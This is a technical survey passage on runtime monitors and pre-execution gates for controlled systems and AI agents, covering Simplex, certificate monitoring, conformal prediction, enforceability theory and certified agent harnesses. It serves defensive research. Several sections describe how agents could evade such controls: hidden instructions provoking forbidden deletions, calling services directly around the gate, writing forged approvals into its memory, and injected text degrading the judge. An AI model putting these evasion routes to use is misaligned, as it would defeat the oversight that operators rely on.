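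The car that is 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² covers at most 5.25 m in half a second, so a monitor that checked only that half second would find only safe states. But if the car accelerates at the full 2 m/s² throughout, it ends up 9.75 m from the wall at 11 m/s and needs 15.1 m to stop. The monitor therefore also has to check that the fallback would work from every state in which it might take over. ModelPlex's prediction monitor does this for a single control cycle.

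### The Simplex architecture

Sha introduces the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a sorting program. An engineer has proved a slow program correct but can't verify a fast one. The system lets the fast program reorder the items in a list, but not add, remove or change any, and then checks in one pass that they are in order. If the fast program is late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, even if a person does the fast program's job.

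A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list because often nobody can tell whether the command is right. The *Simplex architecture*, a design from the 1990s, instead checks whether a simple, trusted controller could still recover from the state to which the command leads. An unverified *advanced controller* normally runs the system, and a *decision module* switches to a verified *baseline controller* before recovery becomes impossible. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept every other command without proof that it is right.

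Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

### Renewing a plan at every step

The original design needs a proof that the baseline controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that no direct method produces such a controller when the system's dynamics are nonlinear. In their version neither controller needs a proof, because the decision module checks a complete backup plan at every step:

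1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller adds further commands that should bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module simulates this plan, or computes its reachable sets if there are disturbances. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise the stored plan stays.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the system keeps repeating it.

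A plan passes only if it is *permanently safe*, which means that the system stays in acceptable states while it carries out the plan's commands and then repeats the last one forever. For a car, the last command can be to stay stopped.

The car on the track of numbered squares is an example. It needs $v(v-1)/2$ free squares to brake from speed $v$. Suppose the advanced controller is set to drive as fast as possible, up to the top speed of 3.

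| Step | Free squares | Speed | Proposal | Free squares afterwards, and squares needed to brake | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | speed up | 4, needs 3 | speeds up |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | keep speed | 1, needs 3 | brakes, as in the stored plan |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | keep speed | 0, needs 1 | brakes, as in the stored plan |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | keep speed | 0, needs 0 | keeps speed |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | keep speed | hits the wall | brakes and stops |

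At step 3 the advanced controller regains control because its proposal leaves enough room again.

Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start. At each step, the decision module keeps that plan or replaces it with another permanently safe one. The system then carries out the plan's first command, and the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. The system is therefore always following a permanently safe plan. If a check takes too long, the decision module abandons the check and uses the stored plan.

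The proof assumes a correct decision module, an accurate model of the system, and a safe plan at the start. It would also hold for a decision module that rejected every proposal, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem. It shows that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to recover, if the baseline controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and if the decision module accepts every safe plan. In one of their simulations, neural networks steered a group of F-16 aircraft across a circle, and two aircraft collided. With the decision module in place, all 15 aircraft crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

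### The aviation standard

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), ASTM International's standard F3269 for uncrewed aircraft, describes the same design. It calls the unverified part the *complex function* and the fallback the *recovery function*. A *safety monitor* watches the aircraft, the complex function or both, and a switch selects which function's output the aircraft uses. An *input manager* checks incoming data before the monitor uses them. A person may act as either the complex function or the recovery function.

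The standard has two kinds of limit. The aircraft must never exceed the *predefined bounds*, and exceeding one counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The *trigger threshold*, which designers derive from the bounds, is the point at which the monitor switches to recovery. For the car, the wall is the bound, and the threshold is the stopping distance plus the distance the car travels before the brakes take effect.

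*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the standard's 2021 edition and traces the design back to Simplex. The monitor, switch and recovery function have to meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. For every condition in which the aircraft will operate, designers also need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they have to build it or rule out operation in that condition. According to ASTM, engineers can then update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval.

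*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes a design for taxiing aircraft based on the standard. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line. One of the monitor's rules raises an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than 10 seconds. Fallbacks range from dead reckoning, which estimates position from earlier movement, to stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

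### Checking a learned barrier along the way

A valid barrier certificate would make much of this lookahead unnecessary, since it covers all future steps. But when the barrier is a neural network, someone has to verify that its conditions hold throughout the state space. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, explain why this computation quickly becomes too large. If a grid with 100 points per dimension is fine enough, a six-dimensional system needs $100^6$ points, or a trillion. A single path through the same space needs about 100. The system will never visit most of the grid points, so most of the verification is unnecessary.

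Their monitor checks only the region ahead. They tested it on a simulated satellite that approaches another one and has to stay within a safe region. Position and velocity give the state six dimensions. At each step:

1. The monitor computes a cone of states that the satellite could reach within the horizon, using known limits on its thrust.
2. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the satellite is safe for that long whether or not the barrier is valid, and the monitor waits for the next reading.
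3. Otherwise the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point on the barrier's boundary, where $B = 0$.
4. It checks the barrier condition around that point and then in neighbouring regions, as far as the cone extends. If the condition fails anywhere, a fallback takes over.

The fourth step is fast because each unit in the network outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network is therefore a linear function in any region where the same units are active, and the barrier condition there becomes a set of linear inequalities.

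The check also takes time. If a reading arrives every $\varepsilon$ seconds and a check takes up to $\varepsilon$ seconds, the monitor relies on each result until the next one arrives, up to $2\varepsilon$ seconds after the reading. The fallback then needs $h$ seconds to work, so each check has to cover $2\varepsilon + h$ seconds. For a car with readings every 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 2.5 seconds, each check would have to cover 2.7 seconds.

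A positive verdict supports a claim only about the satellite's path so far and for the next $h$ seconds, so the barrier may still be invalid elsewhere. In the experiments, a conventional verification tool had already proved one of the barriers invalid. Over 323 runs from random starting states, the monitor raised a warning about this barrier in 5 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. In the other 142 runs, even the longer lookahead found no violation. A warning also doesn't mean that the satellite was about to leave the safe region, because the cone contains many states that the satellite would never have entered.

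For another barrier, the verification tool had not finished after two hours, while the monitor found violations. Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, and the satellite received a new command every 100 milliseconds. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, and an average can't show that they all did. Henzinger and colleagues add that checks may take longer near the barrier's boundary, because the cone then intersects more regions. The fallback also has the least time to work near the boundary.

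### Betting against a certificate

The reachable set assumes fixed limits on disturbances. If disturbances are random, engineers may only be able to prove that an accident is unlikely. A *supermartingale certificate* is a function of the state whose expected value never rises from one step to the next (or, for some purposes, falls by a set amount). For safety, $B$ has to be at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 in every unsafe state, and as long as the system is safe it must satisfy

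$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t\big] \le B(x_t).$$

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $B(x_0)$. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with 2 cents, never goes into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games. The gambler has at most a 2% chance of ever holding a euro, because if the chance were higher, their average wealth would exceed the 2 cents they started with.

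The inequality depends on how the real system behaves, and a stronger wind or a worn part can break it. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues) and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues), both from October 2026, present monitors for this problem. Both monitors have to work from a single run. A rise in $B$ in one step does not prove that the inequality is broken, since $B$ can rise by chance even when the certificate is valid.

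Their monitors therefore place imaginary bets that $B$ will rise. In Cao and colleagues' version, the monitor starts with a wealth of $M_0 = 1$, chooses a stake $\lambda_t$ before each step, and updates its wealth by

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\big).$$

The stake is small enough to keep the wealth from going below zero. If the certificate is valid, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so by the gambler argument the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 5\%$, the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. This test is *anytime-valid*, which means that the probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 5%, however often the monitor checks. With an ordinary test designed for a single check, each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

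Giacobbe and colleagues use the example of a robot that climbs a hill towards a target. Each step moves the robot 0.01 units forwards or, if it slips, 0.01 units back, and the certificate assumes a slip probability of 1/4. The monitor scores $+\tfrac34$ for a slip and $-\tfrac14$ for a forward step. With a constant stake of $\tfrac12$, a slip multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, these factors average exactly 1. If it slips half the time, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps. A slip rate of 26% also makes the certificate invalid, but the monitor would typically need more than 11,000 steps to reach the same wealth, even with the best stake for that rate.

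The robot's certificate proves that the robot will eventually reach its target. No finite run can refute this claim, but the monitor can collect evidence that the proof no longer applies.

Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the stake from past scores. One weights all scores equally, one favours recent scores, and one favours scores from nearby states. They changed a simulated system so that its certificate was no longer valid, and the table shows how many of 50 runs then led to an alarm.

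| Change to the system | Steps that violate the condition (median) | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 24.9% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Controller loses 5% of its strength | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Controller loses 20% of its strength | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

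In the building, the condition fails in some states but holds on average along the run, so only the monitor that compares nearby states detects the problem. In the fourth row, every step violates the condition, but in most runs none of the three monitors raised an alarm because the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

The 5% limits how often the monitor raises an alarm when the certificate is valid. It does not limit how often the monitor misses an invalid certificate, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that the certificate is valid. For one of Cao and colleagues' invalid barriers, the monitor raised no alarm in the first 100 steps because the evidence took about 300 steps to build up. The limit also applies to each run separately. A firm with a valid certificate and a thousand runs could get about 50 false alarms, unless it divides the 5% among the runs, which makes each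 test less sensitive.

Cao and colleagues ran two systems with valid barriers a thousand times from each of a thousand starting states, and false alarms stayed well below the limit. The highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% for one system and zero for the other. For two systems with invalid barriers, about 80% of the starting states had alarm rates above 5%. One of these two systems never left its safe region, although almost half of its runs led to an alarm at the default setting. An alarm shows that the certificate is no longer supported, but the system may still be safe.

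They also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm, controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. With the monitor's alarms stopping the arm, this fell to 19. In some of those 19, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

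To get alarms this early, Cao and colleagues lowered the threshold at the start of each run, and at that setting the theorem allows false alarms in up to 27% of runs. With the usual threshold and a 10% limit on false alarms, 40 runs left the workspace. Stopping the arm did not increase the number of tasks it completed, which was 12 without the monitor and 10 with it. After Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct the model's commands, the arm completed 101 tasks and left the workspace once.

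### Forecasts with a margin of error

Such a monitor tests a proof that already exists. *Conformal prediction* needs no proof, only a forecast and a record of how wrong earlier forecasts were. Suppose a program forecasts how far a car will be from the nearest obstacle in two seconds. For each of $n$ earlier runs, an engineer calculates the error $e_i$, the forecast distance minus the actual one. The margin is

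$$q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } e_1, \ldots, e_n,$$

and for a new run with forecast $\hat d$ and actual distance $d$,

$$P\big(d \ge \hat d - q\big) \ \ge\ 1 - \delta.$$

With 99 runs and $\delta = 5\%$, $q$ is the 95th smallest error. If the new run resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. If $q$ is 1.8 m and the forecast is 6 m, the car will be at least 4.2 m away with that probability. If the forecast is 1.5 m, the lower limit is below zero, and the monitor gives a warning. The formula works for any forecasting program, but an inaccurate one produces a large $q$ and many needless warnings.

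Several monitors apply this method to rules written in temporal logic, including a 2023 monitor by Lindemann, Qin and colleagues. Cao and colleagues object that such methods give only average or long-run guarantees. If one run in twenty takes place on ice, for example, the forecast could be wrong on every icy run and still be right 95% of the time. The 95% guarantee also covers only one forecast per run, so a monitor that makes a new forecast every second can be wrong at least once in many more than 5% of runs.

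The assumption that new runs resemble the calibration runs is hard to maintain for AI systems. Updating the controller after calibration changes the runs, and so does adding a monitor that intervenes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that a margin calibrated on one controller's runs doesn't by itself cover other controllers. A firm that replaces its language model every few months would need new calibration runs each time.

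### Watching the assumptions of a proof

A monitor can also test the assumptions of a design-time proof one by one. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose this for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Their proof assumes, for example, that the vehicle moves as the model predicts and that its sonar measures the distance to the pipeline within a known error. A strong current could violate the first assumption, and murky water could violate the second.

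Some assumptions matter only in certain situations. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the measured distance to it must be accurate, but the risk of missing that obstacle no longer matters. If the vehicle has detected nothing, the main concern is that it has missed an obstacle. (The formula in the paper appears to swap the conditions on missed and imaginary obstacles.) The monitor avoids needless alarms by tracking only the relevant assumptions.

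Each assumption has its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds. If four relevant assumptions each hold with 95% probability, all four hold with at least 80% probability, even if their failures are related. That 80% is a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle is safe, because a broken assumption doesn't always lead to harm. The proposal is a position paper without test results, and it depends on accurate probability estimates.

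Wan and colleagues' result, from September 2026, divides the whole risk of a run between the design-time proof and the runtime checks. They consider a gate that can't observe the state exactly and keeps a set of states that might be the true one. The probability that a rule is broken during a run of $T$ steps is then at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the gate's set. $\varepsilon_t$ is an upper bound on the probability that, at step $t$, the gate permits an action that would be unsafe in some state in the set. $\eta$ is the probability that the design-time proof fails, for instance because the fallback doesn't work as promised. If the gate uses a correct deterministic calculation, every $\varepsilon_t$ is zero. Simplex is the special case in which the gate also knows the exact state, so only $\eta$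 remains.

The limit holds for any controller, even one that tries to deceive the gate or is replaced mid-run, provided that no action bypasses the gate. But the gate has to decide in advance which actions it will permit. If it tests each proposal separately, its chance of wrongly accepting at least one grows with the number of bad proposals. With a 5% chance of error on each bad proposal and independent errors, that chance is 40% after ten bad proposals and 92% after 50. AI agents routinely try again after a refusal, so this can happen without bad intent.

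Suppose the payments assistant's bank is slow and the gate can't determine whether 60 or 75 euros have gone out today. The gate should permit transfers of up to 25 euros, which are within the cap in both cases. The assistant can then retry any number of times, because the gate applies the same limit to every proposal.

Sometimes no useful action is safe in every possible state. Wan and colleagues prove that if an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, then

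$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the gate's risk of permitting an unsafe action in the second situation, $\beta$ is the probability that it refuses the action in the first, and $\delta$ measures how different the two situations look to the gate, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). In the example with the forged bank details, a gate that doesn't see account numbers can't tell the honest payment from the fraudulent one, so $\delta = 0$. If it lets 99% of the honest payments through, it also lets through at least 99% of the fraudulent ones.

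### When stopping does harm

All these designs need a safe fallback, and many AI actions seem to have none. Suppose the payments assistant is moving the firm's electricity payments to a new bank. It cancels the standing order at the old bank, and then the gate blocks its next action. The electricity bill will go unpaid, even though nothing in the account is wrong.

Stopping is only one kind of fallback. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest having a group of aircraft fly in separate circles until a person can intervene. Similarly, under the black-box rule, the gate would allow the cancellation only if there were a stored plan that leaves the firm with a working standing order, such as setting up the old one again. It is easier to set up the new order before cancelling the old one, so that stopping is harmless at every point.

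A recovery plan is only as reliable as the model used to predict its effects. Engineers can measure how a car brakes, but it is harder to predict how a bank will respond to a request to restore a standing order. It might take a week, or refuse. A plan can also stop working as time passes. If an assistant has sent an email with a mistake in it, a correction may work only before the recipient acts on the email.

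For some actions there is no plan, since nobody can unsend an email or recall money that a fraudster has withdrawn. The gate then has to decide before the action starts, when refusing may still be safe. If refusing would also do harm, as with an urgent payment for medicine, no permanently safe plan exists and the theorem doesn't apply. The solution in F3269 is to keep the system out of such situations, which limits what the firm can let the assistant do. If the assistant ends up in one anyway, the gate can at best choose the less harmful option, and the result can't truthfully be certified as safe.

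## Which rules can be enforced before an action executes

A gate can keep the payments assistant within its daily cap by refusing transfers, but it cannot make the bank send a receipt that way. Researchers have worked out fairly exactly which rules can be enforced by refusal alone.

### Intercept, check, commit

As with the blocked 30-euro transfer, a gate intercepts each proposed call, computes the state it would produce, and lets the call execute only if that state satisfies the rule. This works only if the gate can predict the call's result, which is often impossible. For example, a software test may pass or fail, and a person may refuse a request. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* therefore treats such outcomes as separate, *uncontrollable* events, which the gate can observe but not block. Before the agent runs, a program finds the states from which no series of uncontrollable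 events leads to a forbidden state. The gate then blocks every action that would lead to a state outside this set.

The paper's example is an agent that releases software at a company where an incident can freeze all releases. If a rollout is a single step, nothing can stop it once it has started, so the release may go live after a freeze has begun. A safe gate would therefore have to refuse every rollout. Splitting the rollout into two phases solves this, because the gate can still refuse the second phase if a freeze has begun.

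### Monitors that can only halt a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program. Such a monitor observes only one run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The monitor can't predict later steps, so it can't allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will repair it. It must act after finitely many steps, so every run that breaks the rule must break it at a definite step. Only safety properties meet all these requirements, so they are the only rules this kind of monitor can enforce.

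A monitor that sees only a single run can't enforce the rule "the assistant's messages reveal nothing about the account balance", because whether a message reveals the balance depends on what the assistant would have written if the balance had been different. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as "no messages after reading the balance", but it will then block many harmless messages.

Schneider also considers a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can halt the seller for doing anything other than delivering the service, but it can't guarantee delivery because a halted seller can't deliver.

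Monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after a monitor halts the program. If the limit is ten program steps instead, the monitor can halt the program before the eleventh. The five-minute deadline for answering the payments assistant's requests has the same problem as the ten-second limit. A missed deadline can be detected, but no gate can enforce the deadline, because a gate can't make the approver reply.

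### Monitors that edit

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can halt a program and can also drop actions, insert new ones, or do both. A monitor that can both drop and insert actions is an *edit automaton*. The paper sets two conditions for enforcing a rule. *Soundness* requires that the monitor's output obey the rule. *Transparency* requires that the monitor preserve the meaning of any run that already obeys it. Without transparency, a monitor that blocked everything would count as enforcing the rule.

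Ligatti and colleagues show that monitors can enforce only safety properties, however much editing they can do, if the program may attempt actions in any order and the monitor has to pass on each action of an obedient program before it looks at the next. When the actions so far break the rule but a later action could repair it, the monitor has to change something now, in case the program stops here. If the program then makes the repair, the monitor has altered a run that obeyed the rule.

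Editing helps when the output may differ from the input as long as it has the same effect. For example, suppose a rule requires users to log in with authentication, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone. The monitor can drop the unauthenticated login, which prevents a violation if no authenticated login follows and leaves the effect unchanged if one does. An edit automaton can also hold back an action and reinsert it once it is clear that the whole sequence follows the rule.

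### Irreversible actions

AI agents often take actions that nobody can undo or usefully delay. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) presents a theory of gates for such agents. A gate may allow, block or replace each proposed action, but it must decide before the action takes effect. It must also be sound and leave every action of a lawful run unchanged.

Ray proves that a deterministic gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise the rule's *good prefixes*, meaning all finite traces that do not yet contain a violation. This definition is broader than the earlier one. The theorem also assumes that at least one run obeys the rule. What the gate can recognise depends on its memory and the facts it can look up. A gate that can recognise the good prefixes is straightforward to build, since it only has to refuse any action that would turn a good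 prefix into a bad one.

"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property. Suppose some gate enforced it anyway:

1. In one run, the agent pays and then confirms. This run obeys the rule, so the gate must allow the payment, and must do so before the confirmation.
2. In another run, the agent pays and never confirms. When the agent proposes the payment, this run looks exactly like the other one, so the gate allows the payment here too.
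3. Nobody can take the payment back, and no confirmation follows. The gate has allowed a run that breaks the rule, so it doesn't enforce the rule after all.

Replacing the payment doesn't help, because a different action would alter the lawful run and an equivalent payment would leave the gate with the same problem. Deciding at random doesn't help either, because the gate has to allow the lawful payment with certainty.

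The argument applies to every rule that isn't a safety property. For any such rule, some run breaks it even though each beginning of that run could still be extended to a run that obeys it. The gate therefore has to allow every action in the run that breaks the rule.

An edit automaton could enforce the rule by holding the payment until the agent confirms. But this fails if the confirmation is the bank's response to the payment, because the bank can't respond to a payment it hasn't received. A firm can often reverse the order and require the approver's confirmation before the payment. That rule is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it.

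### Testing a rule before using it

A badly written rule may never block anything. Ray proves that no program can always determine in advance whether a rule has this flaw, if rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so a rule can forbid the step at which a simulated program halts. A program that could always tell whether such a rule ever blocks anything would therefore solve the halting problem. A gate can still enforce such a rule, because it only has to simulate one more instruction at each step.

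The question becomes decidable if counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and the counters for different recipients don't interact. Ray shows that the problem is then in PSPACE, so a program can solve it with a reasonable amount of memory, although perhaps not quickly. Two shortcuts make this possible:

- If the cap is 100 euros, all totals above 100 are equivalent. The program needs to distinguish only 102 values, from 0 to "101 or more".
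- Since recipients don't interact, some recipient can exceed the cap exactly when a single representative one can. The program can ignore the others.

This class includes a daily cap for each recipient, a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access, and a requirement to log in before reading a file. The daily cap needs no reset because each date has its own counter, but a trusted clock must supply the date.

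### When the rule needs a judge

A gate can read the amount of a transfer, but to enforce "never email personal data to anyone outside the approved list", it needs a judge, usually a classifier or a language model, to score how likely a text is to contain personal data. The gate blocks emails that score above a threshold. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless emails but lets more violations through.

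For any given rate of missed violations, the scores limit how low the rate of wrongly blocked emails can be. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that the gate reaches this limit by blocking the emails whose scores are most typical of violations relative to harmless emails. To improve the trade-off, the gate needs better information, such as whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page.

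Turning each score into a yes or no too early also loses information. In an example from *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, an agent is about to send an outside service a text based on two messages. A classifier gives one message a 45% probability of referring to a confidential matter and the other a 25% probability. A gate that applies a 50% threshold to each message separately treats both as harmless and allows the call. But the probability that at least one of them is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not. A gate that applied the threshold to the combined probability would block the call.

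Small error rates add up over an agent's repeated attempts, so each step needs a much stricter limit than the whole task. To keep the chance of letting any violation through in 20 steps to 5%, without assuming that the judge's errors are independent, the gate can miss at most $5\%/20 = 0.25\%$ of violations at each step. Ray uses the conformal method to set the threshold from $n$ labelled violations. For a target of 0.25%, the threshold is the $\lfloor 0.0025\,(n+1) \rfloor$-th lowest score among them. With fewer than 399 examples, this rank is zero, and the gate must block everything to meet the target. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the 5% by 20, but the recorded tasks must then resemble future ones as a whole.

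Attackers can weaken the guarantee by adding text that the judge reads. If the added text raises the miss rate by up to $\eta$ at each of $H$ steps, Ray's bound on the risk grows by $H\eta$. For example, an increase of one percentage point per step over 20 steps adds 20 percentage points to the bound.

The gate can also undermine the calibration, because an agent may try something else after a refusal. Ray shows with a small example why recordings made without a gate can't reveal this. Suppose two agents each start with an email that contains personal data half the time, and the judge gives every email the same score. If the first email goes out, the next one is always harmless for both agents, so their recordings without a gate look alike. If the gate blocks the first email, agent A's next one is harmless, but agent B's contains personal data half the time.

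To prevent any personal data from getting out, the gate must block every first email, and half of those blocks are mistakes. With agent A, it can then allow the second email, so it wrongly blocks an average of 0.5 emails per task. With agent B, it must also block the second email, which raises the average to 1. A firm can discover this difference only by running the agents with the gate in place. When Ray did this with a real agent, some attacks succeeded only with the gate in place.

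Retries matter even if the gate never makes a mistake. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* proves that a gate that refuses as little as possible at each step can end up refusing more often than a stricter one. Suppose that half the time an agent proposes to open a folder, which is safe, and otherwise it finishes its task directly. In the folder, a hidden instruction makes it propose a forbidden deletion 90% of the time, and otherwise it leaves and finishes. A gate that allows the folder refuses 4.5 proposals per task on average, while one that refuses the folder refuses only one. (The calculation assumes that a refusal doesn't change the agent's probabilities, which may not be true of a real one.)

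### From the model to the running system

The harness tracks approvals and budgets with a *Petri net*, a model in which every action uses up some marks and creates others. An action can't happen if the marks it needs are missing. For example, each approval creates one mark and each deployment uses one up, so a single approval can't authorise two deployments. The net can track any number of unused approvals, a case Ray's decidable class excludes because the number goes down as well as up.

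The harness executes a proposal only if it passes four checks. An interface must be able to translate it into a known action, a validator must accept its content, the net must hold the required marks, and the action must not lead to a state from which uncontrollable events could cause harm. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to propose deploying immediately, the harness blocks the deployment, however the instruction is worded, because the net holds no approval mark.

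The paper proves that, under four assumptions, a gate that is safe in the net also keeps the real system safe. It describes how a system that violates only one of these assumptions can reach an unsafe state.

| Assumption | What it requires | How its failure leads to an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|
| Initial correspondence | The net's starting marks describe the system's real starting state | The net starts with an approval that no person gave |
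| Step simulation | Each real step has the effect that the net records for it | The interface treats a call that deletes the production database as one that deletes the test copy |
| Safety reflection | If the net's state isn't forbidden, the real state is safe | The list of forbidden states omits those in which a credential has leaked |
| Complete mediation of actions | Every consequential action passes through the gate | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line |
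| Complete mediation of events | Every relevant outside event reaches the net | An incident freezes releases, but nobody reports it to the net, so the gate allows a release |

In the paper, the last two rows are two parts of one assumption. The people who write the net are responsible for the starting marks and the forbidden states. The interface and the net's software must ensure that the steps match, and the interface is the part most prone to error, according to the paper. The software must also handle proposals and events one at a time, with no event between an action and its record.

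Complete mediation of actions is hard to achieve. Schneider points out that a rule about sending messages works only if "send" covers every way of sending one, including some that may lie deep within the system. A gate on the email tool does not stop a script from uploading the same text to a website. The practical solution is to remove the agent's other means of acting by running it in a sandbox and letting only a trusted broker hold the passwords and keys that the tools require. If the agent finds another route to the deployment service, it then has no credentials to use there. The agent must also be unable to write to the gate's memory, because otherwise it could create its own approvals.

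A sandbox can't ensure that outside events reach the net. The harness receives the results of its own calls directly, and it can require people to give approvals through its own interface. Other events reach the net only if someone reports them. If an event arrives that doesn't fit the net, the harness stops admitting actions and calls a person, but an unreported event can't trigger this. It therefore seems best to have the gate query the source of release freezes before each release.

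Even if all the assumptions hold, the net doesn't check the content of permitted actions, so an approved patch may contain a backdoor. The validator could check for some of these problems, but the proof doesn't cover how well it does so.

### "No certificate, no execution"

A gate normally checks one action at a time. *No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu, Wang and Capponi, May 2026) proposes that an agent instead submit a whole plan, with its steps, evidence and approvals. A separate certifier then issues a certificate, rejects the plan, or refers it to a stronger certifier or a person. The agent's own explanation doesn't count as a certificate.

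One example is a rule that allows at most five queries to a protected database within a certain period. A gate that counts queries would stop the sixth, but only after the first five had gone through, whereas a certifier can reject a plan with six queries before it starts.

The safety proof is that the system executes only certified plans, and a sound certifier certifies only permissible ones. The proof also requires that if execution departs from the plan, the system halts, undoes the change or asks for help before it does anything irreversible. Certifying a whole plan in advance seems hard to reconcile with how agents work. The payments assistant, for example, doesn't know how much to pay until it has read the bill, so it would have to get its plan certified in stages. If each stage is a single action, the certifier is a gate that checks each action before it executes.

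A more basic difficulty is that most useful actions have no formal definition of when they are permissible. Suppose a supplier complains about a late payment and the assistant drafts a reply. A rule can require that the reply go to the supplier's registered address and contain no account numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of a fair reply. If the policy leaves fairness out, the certificate doesn't cover it. If the policy relies on a judge to assess fairness, the result is again subject to the judge's errors. If a person has to approve the reply, the certificate shows only that the person approved it.

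Liu and colleagues provide a way to measure part of the cost. If $g$ is the share of proposed plans that are impermissible and $m$ is the share that are permissible but that the certifier can't certify, a sound certifier lets through

$$y = 1 - g - m.$$

If 10 of 100 plans break the policy and the certifier can't handle 60 of the other 90, only 30 go ahead without further review. The formula assumes that the policy classifies every plan as permissible or impermissible, but no such policy exists for deciding whether a reply is fair.

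The evidence they require depends on the action. Logging is enough for actions with no outside effect, while regulated or irreversible ones need proof of authorisation and risk checks. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) similarly proposes certificates only for selected actions. This approach suits payments, deletions and software releases, where a firm can state a cap or an approval requirement exactly and a mistake may be permanent. It works less well for the supplier's complaint, because a tactless reply is also irreversible once sent.

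## Test results for certified AI agents

A firm can state a cap or an approval requirement exactly, but it often doesn't know what a permitted action will do. A file command may not work as intended, a redaction tool may miss a name, and a script may contact a server that doesn't appear in its command line. Three research groups tested gates for such cases on recorded or live agents in 2026, and Amazon launched a commercial service.

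### A risk bound computed from logs

Baheri and Wei calculate an upper bound on the probability that an agent does irreversible harm during a task of at most $T$ steps. They model the agent's work as a *controlled Markov chain*, a finite set of states in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Each state is a combination of yes/no facts that an engineer has chosen. One action, HALT, hands the task to a person and is always available.

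If the engineer knew all these probabilities, they could easily find the worst model that could run behind the gate. In each state, that model would choose the permitted action with the highest probability of eventual harm. A model that remembers the whole transcript can't be more likely to cause harm, because earlier parts of the transcript don't affect what a call does.

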